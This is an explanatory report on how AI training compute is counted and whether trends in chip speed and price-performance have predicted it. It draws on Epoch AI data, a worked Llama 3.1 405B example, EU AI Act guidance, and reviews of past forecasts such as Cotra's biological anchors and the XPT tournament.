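# Whether trends in AI hardware will keep predicting training compute as chip designs diversify

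## What do the hardware metrics measure, and how is training compute counted?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to track progress in AI because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because outsiders can often estimate it when a developer discloses little else. The European Union's AI Act also uses it, treating a general-purpose model as a likely source of systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call training compute the best proxy for capability available before a model's release. They add that its link with capability has weakened as developers shift effort to later stages of training.

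People who forecast training compute commonly start from trends in AI chips. The chips' speed and speed per dollar have grown at steady exponential rates, which are easy to extrapolate. Much of the data comes from one research institute, Epoch AI, and the longest series rest mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei now also supply AI chips in quantity, and their designs differ. Whether the old trends still help predict the compute used in future training runs depends partly on what the hardware metrics measure, and partly on how much training compute depends on factors other than chip speed.

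### What the chip does, and how fast

A neural network stores what it has learned in parameters, which are numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. To process text, a chip multiplies the numbers that represent the text by these matrices, layer after layer. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the network's predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce output, uses the same multiplications but doesn't adjust the parameters. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or adapted for this arithmetic, such as a GPU or Google's TPU.

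Matrix multiplication suits specialised hardware because it uses each number many times. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, including the result. A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte moved. When arithmetic intensity is low, the chip's memory bandwidth (the bytes per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units) limits the speed, and faster arithmetic does not help.

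A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip performs per second. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some writers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two. The standard formulas for training compute count it as two.

Peak performance is the highest FLOP/s a chip can reach in theory. Manufacturers publish it on the data sheet separately for each number format, or precision, which sets how many bits represent each number. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement, so a chip can process more of them per second. For the H100, which Nvidia sold in larger numbers than any other AI chip in 2023 and 2024, Nvidia gives a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 in the 8-bit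 FP8. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the chip's gain over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at about 15-fold at 16 bits and 30-fold at 8. These gains are far larger than shorter numbers alone would give, because much of the speedup comes from circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. A chip's speed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the format, and a trend line that changes format partway will show a jump that does not appear in any single format.

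Price-performance is a chip's peak performance divided by its price. Epoch AI assumes each chip lasts two years and reports the FLOP per dollar over that life. This multiplies every chip's figure by the same constant (two years is about 63 million seconds), so it doesn't change the growth rate. Price-performance is harder to calculate for custom chips, the accelerators designed by or for a cloud company, because they may have no list price. Epoch estimated TPU prices from Google's rental rates, assuming that 40% of the rent was profit.

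Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak 8-bit performance divided by the H100's, using dense figures, which exclude the higher speeds a chip can reach by skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch chose 8 bits because it understands that the format is widely used for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training. US export rules instead use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The choice of format hardly matters for the H100's TPP, because 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 are both roughly 15,800. It would matter for a chip whose speed did not double when the bits halved. Epoch calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications.

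### Two ways to count

The model-based method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which determines how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, because the chip has to calculate how the error depends on both the inputs and the parameters of each layer.

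N must count only the parameters used for each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of the network's specialised parts. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the training compute of one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times as much, and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

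The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak performance that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Developers mostly report utilization as model FLOP utilization (MFU). They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations the model needs per token, then divide by the combined peak performance of all the chips.

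That definition makes the two methods less independent than they look. A developer who derives utilization from 6N and then uses it in the hardware formula has used the model-based count twice. Checking one method against the other requires a separate record of how long the chips ran.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is an old model by now, but Meta published enough about it to try both formulas. The Llama Team at Meta (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

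6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is also the total the team states. On the hardware side, it trained on up to 16,384 H100s in BF16. In the main configuration each chip delivered 400 teraFLOP/s, which the team reports as 41% MFU (400 divided by 989 is nearer 40%, so there is some rounding). Taking 40%, the cluster performed

16,384 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

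and needed about 5.85 million seconds, or 68 days, to reach 3.8 × 10^25.

The hardware formula implies that the run took 68 days. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, or 78 days on 16,384 chips, which is about 16% longer. At 40% utilization, those GPU-hours give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The paper also describes 466 interruptions over 54 days, but that period is a less useful check because it was only a snapshot of the run. At the same rate, 54 days would have yielded 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

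Two omissions probably explain most of the gap. The first is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text. The computation it requires grows with the length of the text, and 6ND leaves it out. When Erben and colleagues counted Llama's operations in detail, including attention and the longer training texts, they got 4.06 × 10^25. Nvidia's figure for one sequence of 8,192 tokens on this model is also higher than 6N gives, by about 9%. The second omission is lost time. The Llama Team reports that useful training filled "higher than 90%" of the elapsed time, so some GPU-hours went to restarts and maintenance. With 41% MFU and exactly 90% useful time, 30.84 million GPU-hours work out at 4.05 × 10^25, almost the detailed count. The match is partly luck, because 90% is a minimum, MFU ranged from 38% to 43% across the stages of the run, and the GPU-hours may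 cover work beyond the main training stage.

Agreement this close depends on knowing the utilization. Erben and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even with some inputs guessed. A bad guess can make the gap larger. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the other formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times the largest dataset in *UberWeb*'s table of open models. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilization, or they spent much of their time on something other than training that model.

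### What the counts leave out

The usual count of training compute leaves out some operations that the chip performs. Training keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. When memory runs short, developers discard these results and run the forward pass again, which adds 2N operations per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a formula for training time from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, that has an 8 where the standard count has a 6 because it includes this repeated work. MFU excludes the repeated work. Including it raises the reported compute for the same model by a third. The Llama Team arranged its memory to avoid the repetition on texts of 8,192 tokens, so the problem does not arise in the main part of that run.

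Failed runs and experiments are a larger gap, and neither formula counts them because analysts normally apply both to the final run alone. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training an open model from the Qwen family. They estimate that the final run cost under $450,000 in GPU time and the whole development about $40 million. The second figure includes staff, outside experts and vendors, so the ratio doesn't measure wasted compute, but they attribute most of the money to reusable research, engineering and experimentation. The $450,000 also excludes the cost of training the original Qwen model.

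6ND is least reliable for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training reinforces the better ones. Generating each token takes a forward pass of 2N operations, but D excludes tokens that never lead to an update. Llama's later training used a simpler, related method in which the team typically drew 10 to 30 answers per prompt and kept the best. With 20 answers of equal length, generation takes 40N operations for every token kept, while training on that token takes 6N. The hardware formula counts this work because the chips are also in use during generation. It still needs the right utilization, though, and a figure measured in ordinary training may not hold during generation. The Llama Team avoided more complex reinforcement learning because it considered it less stable and harder to scale. Its model's training compute is therefore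 easier to count than that of the reasoning models that followed, whose developers rely much more on such training.

The EU's guidelines settle some of these questions. The Commission lets developers use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%, a margin that would cover the 16% gap in the Llama case. Developers may leave out recomputation, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. They must include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

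The Commission also has developers count every operation equally, whatever its number format. Erben and colleagues considered an experimental design that stores each parameter in a single bit. Based on the energy its arithmetic uses, they suggested that the coefficient could fall from 6 to as low as 0.16, but under the Commission's rule it stays at 6. No frontier developer is known to train that way, but equal counting also matters, to a lesser extent, when developers move from 16 bits to 8 or 4. A chip's peak FLOP/s then at least doubles, though each operation handles shorter numbers.

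### One factor among four

In the hardware formula, peak FLOP/s is one of four numbers multiplied together. A chip twice as fast doubles training compute only if the developer uses as many chips, for as long, at the same utilization. Price-performance enters in a similar way. The number of chips equals spending on chips divided by the price of each, so the formula also reads:

C = spending × price-performance × seconds × utilization

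A forecast built on price-performance has thus replaced the number of chips with a budget, and it still needs someone to predict the budget.

Growth rates in this field are reported in several units. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, its doubling time in years is log 2 ÷ log g, so a quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months. Epoch AI found in 2023 that peak 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years, which is equivalent to growth of 35% a year, a tenfold rise in about 7.7 years, or 0.13 orders of magnitude a year.

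When factors multiply, their doublings per year add, but their doubling times do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chip speed doubles every two years, the number of chips in the largest run doubles every year, and run length and utilization stay constant. Training compute then doubles 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 times a year, or once every eight months, and grows 64-fold over four years. If chip speed improves at half that pace, compute grows 32-fold over the same period. If chip speed keeps doubling every two years but developers stop increasing the number of chips, compute grows fourfold.

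## How closely has training compute followed hardware trends?

Until about 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of chip progress. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates for 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952. Across the 19 systems from before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, or grew about 1.5x a year. The paper likens this to Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A laboratory with a steady budget that ran its computers for the same time on each project would have seen similar growth. Nineteen systems over 58 years is a small sample, though, and the paper's range for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months, equivalent to growth of 1.3x to 1.6x a year.

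Growth then sped up sharply. The same authors estimate that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2022, and starting the count in 2012 hardly changes the result. Epoch AI has since extended the series to 428 models and gives a headline figure of 4.4x a year since 2010, though the regression on the same page gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates 5x a year, with an interval of 4x to 6x. Chips improved much more slowly over this period. The 32-bit trend that Epoch measured in 2023 amounts to 1.35x a year.

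### Which models the trend describes

The growth rate depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch's sample has 428 "notable" models, meaning each has a paper with over 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance or has many users. These criteria include many small academic models. The 2023 entries include PeptideBERT, a biology model trained with 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP, and GPT-4, which took roughly 400 million times as much. Time accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so many models fall far from the trend line.

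Forecasters usually care about the largest models. In 2024 Epoch AI defined frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they came out, and found that their training compute grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024. Growth slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018. Epoch tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale up quickly until training runs reached around 10^22 FLOP and required large dedicated clusters and better chips. If that is right, hardware has constrained the largest runs more since 2018 than it did before.

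Growth in training compute also slowed for language models. The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but much of that was catching up from a low base. After the largest ones reached the frontier around mid-2020, their training compute grew about 5x a year, with a wide interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems published in 2017 that play the board game Go, are outliers in the frontier trend. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, they were the first models above 10^23 FLOP and used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Growth therefore looks fast in data that ends soon after their publication and slow in data that begins with them. OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more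 than 11x a year. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov put the doubling time for 2018 to 2020 at more than two years, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to the assumption of a single trend. They fitted a separate line to the large-scale models from AlphaGo onwards and got a doubling time of 9.9 months. But they had picked those models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. Epoch AI later used a simpler method and excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the estimate of frontier growth after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Over six years, growth would be 5,500-fold at the higher rate and 1,300-fold at the lower one.

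The AlphaGo estimates have since fallen to less than a hundredth of their earlier values. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20. Its *Changelog* has no entry explaining the revision. Most of the original compute went into simulating games to generate training data, so a narrower definition of training might account for the drop, but this is a guess.

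### Where the growth since 2018 came from

Epoch AI has split the growth of frontier training compute into the factors of the hardware formula. Using models in the top 10 from 2018 onwards, it fitted separate exponential trends to chip speed, the number of chips and the length of the run. It got ranges by resampling the models 500 times and refitting the trends. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from its medians.

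| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth | Over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% | 8-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 41% | 23-fold |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% | 13-fold |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | – | 5,300-fold |

The shares come from logarithms, because factors that multiply have logarithms that add. The natural logarithms of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 are 0.344, 0.525 and 0.425, which sum to 1.294. Chip speed's share is then 0.344 ÷ 1.294, or 27%. (The three shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

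Chip speed grew 1.41x a year, doubling about every two years, which is close to the rate at which training compute grew before 2010. Nearly three quarters of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from developers using more chips and running them for longer, and they cannot keep lengthening runs indefinitely.

The three factors do not quite account for the growth in training compute. Their medians multiply to 3.65x a year, against 4.17x for training compute, and this 14% annual gap compounds to a factor of 2.2 over six years. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since a model may have a known chip type but no known training time. When Epoch multiplied the factors only for models that had all three, the product grew 4.27x a year, with no statistically significant difference from the direct estimate.

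Higher utilization may also have contributed to the growth in training compute. Only 22 of the models have utilization estimates, and among those it rose about 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval from no growth to 1.2x. Epoch left it out because the sample was so small. Including it would attribute about 7% of growth to better utilization and bring the product of the medians to 4.0x.

The split is fairly stable under other analysis choices. The number of chips accounts for a larger share in the top 5 models than in the top 10, 48% against 40% in Epoch's own calculation. The start date matters more for chip speed, which grew 1.6x a year in data starting in 2017 and 1.4x in data starting in 2018. Over six years, those rates compound to 17-fold and 8-fold growth, so one year of data can change estimated growth by a factor of two even for hardware, the steadiest of the three trends.

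### What chip speed alone would have predicted

Suppose that a forecaster in 2018 had assumed that training compute would grow as fast as the chips. Even with perfect foresight about chip speed, the forecast for six years later would have been

1.41^6 ≈ 8-fold growth

while the measured rate gives

4.17^6 ≈ 5,300-fold growth.

The forecast based on chip speed alone would have been too low by a factor of nearly 700. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because even at the high end of Epoch's range for chip speed and the low end for training compute, chip speed grew about 10-fold and training compute about 2,700-fold. Including growth in the number of chips, but not in training time, would have raised the forecast to about 180-fold.

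The compute used to train the largest individual models has also grown faster than chip speed. The largest entry in Epoch AI's table as of May 2018 is an image classifier, ResNeXt-101, at 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. If the record had grown only as fast as chip speed, it would have reached about 7 × 10^22 FLOP by May 2024. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, passed that level in October 2019. The record in May 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5,700 times the 2018 figure.

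This comparison depends on the revised AlphaGo figures. Under the older figures, AlphaGo Zero held the record in 2018 with over 10^23 FLOP, and training compute grew less than 500-fold from there to Gemini Ultra. Faster chips alone still fall far short of explaining that growth, but the shortfall differs by more than a factor of ten between the two sets of figures. A trend fitted to the top 10 models depends much less on any single model.

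### A check from the machines

If the decomposition is right, the computers that developers use for training should show similar growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of them from 2019 to early 2025. It includes systems that stood on a single campus, used AI chips and, when they began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Its growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked in the top 10 when they began operating.

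The peak 16-bit performance of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9x and their power needs grew 2.0x. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6x a year, so each accounts for about half of the growth in performance. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had about seven times as many chips, and each was about eight times as fast at 16 bits, so the whole system was more than 50 times as fast.

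Chip speed accounts for a larger share of growth here than in Epoch's decomposition of training compute, partly because a machine's performance does not include how long it runs. Speed per chip also grew faster, at 1.6x a year against 1.41x. Pilz and colleagues note that this rate also exceeds the 1.38x a year for AI chips in general at 16-bit precision. They think this is because the builders of the largest systems buy the best chips available, while the general trend includes average ones. Forecasts that use the growth rate for all chips will therefore tend to understate how quickly the hardware used in frontier training improves.

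The paper then compares the performance of AI systems with what training runs required. It divides each large run's compute by its duration and assumes 40% utilization to estimate how fast a machine the run needed. That requirement grew 3.4x a year, while the performance of the leading company-owned systems, measured in the fastest number format each chip offered, grew 3.0x. Training times grew about 1.4x a year over the same period. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2x, almost exactly the annual growth of training compute in Epoch's decomposition.

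The performance needed for the largest training runs grew 3.4x per year, while the performance of the largest company systems grew 3.0x. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but that doesn't show that the rates are equal. If both rates continued for six years, the performance needed would double relative to the performance available. The largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed, so training runs could grow faster than the systems, and the size of the largest system did not by itself determine the size of the largest run.

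The agreement is reassuring, but the two sets of figures are only partly independent. The figures for machines are new, but those for training runs come from Epoch's database, and three of the four authors list Epoch as an affiliation. Where a run's duration was unknown, they estimated it from a trend. They think their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Coverage of Google's TPUs is especially limited because Google publishes little about where it deploys them.

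### What developers spent

Developers paid for the extra chips and the longer runs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training run for 41 frontier models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023. The estimates count energy and the hardware's depreciation during the run. By this measure, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x.

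Other ways of calculating the cost give similar growth rates but very different totals. Using cloud rental prices, Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.5x a year, though the costs were about twice as high. The price of buying all the hardware also grew 2.5x a year. For GPT-4, they estimated this price at $800 million, compared with $40 million for the share attributable to the training run. Growth rises to about 2.9x a year when models trained on TPUs are excluded. They had to estimate the cost of TPUs because Google does not sell the chips openly.

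Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current growth rates, gives a more recent and higher figure for growth in training costs, 3.5x a year. It puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020 at 5x a year.

Comparing cost with compute gives a second estimate of how much hardware progress contributed. If compute grows 4.17x a year and cost 2.4x, spending accounts for 61% of the growth (the logarithm of 2.4 divided by that of 4.17), and each dollar buys about 1.7x more computation each year. The dashboard's figures imply 78% for spending and a gain of 1.4x per dollar. The two pairs of figures cover different years and models, so the shares are rough, but in both cases spending drove most of the growth. The cost estimates also partly depend on the hardware trend, because Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses 28% of its value each year, a rate they took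 from past improvements in price-performance.

Estimates of how fast training runs have lengthened vary even more. Cottier and colleagues cite 1.2x a year, Pilz and colleagues cite 1.4x, and Epoch's decomposition uses 1.53x. Over six years, runs would become three times as long at the lowest rate and nearly thirteen times as long at the highest.

### Why a close correlation proves little

On a chart with logarithmic axes, training compute plotted against chip speed since 2010 would fall along something like a straight line. It would be easy to read this as evidence that chip speed predicts training compute. But any two quantities that grow exponentially will give a straight line on such a chart, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that chip speed S grows by a factor a each year and compute C by a factor b. Then

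log C = constant + (log b ÷ log a) × log S

and the correlation between the logarithms is perfect whatever a and b are. The same would be true if S were the number of solar panels in the world and it had grown steadily. Both series rise with the calendar, and the chart can't separate the effect of chips from the effect of time.

Epoch's rates since 2018 give a slope (log b ÷ log a) of 4.2, which means that compute rose about 18-fold each time chip speed doubled. The hardware formula implies a slope of 1 if nothing else changes. The rest of the 4.2 reflects growth in the number of chips and the length of runs, which could stop while chips kept improving. Before 2010 the slope was close to 1, so a forecast that assumed it would stay there would have missed nearly all of the later growth.

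A better test would be to check whether the compute used in the largest training runs departs from its trend, perhaps after a delay, when chip speed departs from its own. There are few such episodes to study. Pilz and colleagues identify only three notable chip generations between 2019 and 2025, those of the V100, A100 and H100, which provide just two transitions.

Another test is whether adding chip data to a forecast based on past training compute makes it more accurate for models not used to fit it. Epoch AI has tried something like the forecast without chip data. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 and assuming growth of 4x a year, it projected 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. It estimates that GPT-4 used about twice that. But the 4x rate was based partly on models released after GPT-3. With only data from before June 2020, the growth rate would have been 3.2x a year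 for notable models or 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates put the largest model of March 2023 at between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a nearly ninefold range. Chip data would be useful if they narrowed that range.

Either test would need compute figures that do not depend on chip speed, but some of Epoch's do. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the institute prefers the model-based method. When it can't use that, it uses the hardware formula with an assumed utilization, and it may have to guess the chip from the company and the year. Compute figures estimated this way rise with the chip's peak FLOP/s by construction, so a fair test would exclude those models.

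### How recent the evidence is

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is around 1,600 times GPT-3's total and implies that the record grew 4.2x a year from May 2020, a little below the 5x that Epoch AI finds for the top language models as a group. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the record had kept growing at 5x a year, it would have reached nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026. No published estimate shows whether it did, because the newest model in Epoch AI's trend data dates from September 2025, and the data include none of the closed models that the leading laboratories released in 2026.

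Many of the available estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because the training time and hardware figures rest on secondhand reports. For some models with even less information, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well.

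Random errors of this kind mostly average out in a trend, but a bias that grew over time would not. If Epoch's figures were right for 2018 but three times too high for every frontier model of 2024, the true growth rate would be about 3.5x a year instead of 4.17x. That would still be far above the growth in chip speed.

Even developers that release their models' weights (the trained parameters) often disclose too little about training compute. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 such releases from 17 model families. They used criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which had found that openness was declining again and that compute disclosure still had gaps. Only two releases met the criterion for reporting the compute of the final training run. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, developers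 newly met a compute criterion six times and stopped meeting one ten times. The criteria are strict, and some developers that reported GPU-hours failed because they gave too little detail about the method.

This does limited harm to compute estimates for open models. Outsiders can see their parameter counts, and 37 of the 41 releases met the criterion for training data size, so the 6ND formula often still works. Developers of closed models may publish neither number. As those models drop out of the data, the frontier will look smaller than it is. Two days after Grok 4, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Epoch AI puts at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total.

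## How accurate were past forecasts that used hardware trends?

People used hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive long before anyone tracked training compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and projected when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. He could have been right about how computers would improve but wrong about what human-level AI would require, so a missed date doesn't show that he misjudged the hardware. Later forecasts are easier to check because they give figures in FLOP, dollars or chips for particular years.

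### Extending the 2018 trend

The 3.4-month doubling time for training compute that Amodei and Hernandez published in 2018 described past growth, but it can be extended into a forecast. Starting from ResNeXt-101 in May 2018, six years at that rate would have brought the largest training run to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest run as of May 2024 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extended trend was about 400 times too high. Because chip speed grew only about 1.4x a year, developers would have had to increase the number of chips and the length of runs by a combined factor of eight every year to stay on the trend.

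*Transformative AI and Compute* reports that in 2018 Ryan Carey expected the trend of growth in training compute to end within 3.5 to 10 years. He split the trend into FLOP per dollar and spending, and asked when a single run would cost 1% of US GDP, which he treated as the limit for a national megaproject. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. DeepMind's AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train in 2019. If the cost of the largest run had grown eightfold a year from there, it would have passed $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP at the time, in just under six years.

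Carey was right that the trend would end, but it ended long before spending reached the limit he used. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, about one five-thousandth of that limit. Carey had calculated the longest time the trend could continue, so a forecaster who used his result as a prediction would have greatly overestimated training compute.

### The price of computation and the size of the budget

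Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would drastically change the economy. She based her estimate of the compute required partly on the human brain. To project the compute available, she forecast FLOP per dollar and the largest budget separately, multiplied them, and adjusted for algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with fewer operations.

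Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, but only 31 or 32 of them answered each relevant question. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared their median answers with Cotra's.

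Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, with the price of computation halving every 2.5 years after that. In August 2022 she raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18 for three reasons. She had used Nvidia's V100 as her reference chip, and its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, but large companies paid only a third to a half as much. Utilization had also risen from the third she had assumed to about a half. All three corrections concern how much computation a dollar already bought in 2022. Together they raised her forecast about tenfold, as much as eight years of her assumed price trend would have.

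Cotra's revised figure was too low compared with chips' peak performance, but too high compared with what they achieve in training. Hadshar compared it with Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance, which uses peak performance, and found that chips had already passed it in 2023. Cotra, however, allowed for utilization. GPT-4's final training run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $40 million, which is 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. If that improved by 1.4x a year, it would have reached a little over 10^18 by mid-2025. By this measure, Cotra's first figure was about three times too low and her second about three times too high.

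The superforecasters expected 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar by the end of 2024. The tournament question was about retail prices and peak speed, so the H100 is a fairer test of their forecast. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) lists the H100 at $30,603. At that price, and assuming Epoch's two-year lifetime, it offers 2.0 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at 16 bits and 4.1 × 10^18 at 8 bits, so the forecast was three to six times too low. Hadshar reports that some participants used outdated data and predicted future prices higher than those already available.

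Forecasts of spending were less accurate. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but GPT-4 had already cost more than that. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 over three months in mid-2022. The forecasting tournament ran from June to October of that year, so OpenAI was probably training the model while participants were making their forecasts. Measured growth rates for the cost of the largest run range from 2.4x to 3.5x a year. If the cost grew at those rates after GPT-4's release, it reached about $190 million to $380 million by the end of 2024, or 5 to 11 times the forecast.

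The superforecasters also expected slow growth afterwards, with spending on the largest run doubling every 8.4 years. At that rate, $35 million would grow to only about $300 million by 2050. Even at the slower measured rate, spending on the largest run passed that level around mid-2025.

Cotra erred in the other direction. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and her conservative forecast was $300 million. The same growth rates give between $290 million and $670 million by mid-2025, so her main forecast was probably 1.5 to 3.5 times too high. That range is extrapolated from an uncertain estimate for GPT-4, and a developer may have spent more on an undisclosed run.

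Multiplying Cotra's two original figures gives a prediction for training compute:

$1 billion × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's forecast, made five years earlier, was close to this because she had overestimated the budget and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy by similar factors. Using her revised hardware figure with the same budget would have made the forecast much worse, raising it to 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, more than seven times Grok 4's total. However, Cotra also lowered the probability she gave to a $1 billion training run by 2025.

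The superforecasters' figures were both too low, so their errors did not offset each other. Multiplying the figures gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the record already set by May 2024, and allowing for utilization would lower the result further.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast, drawing on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending and FLOP per dollar would grow. But they did not account for training runs getting longer, and they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

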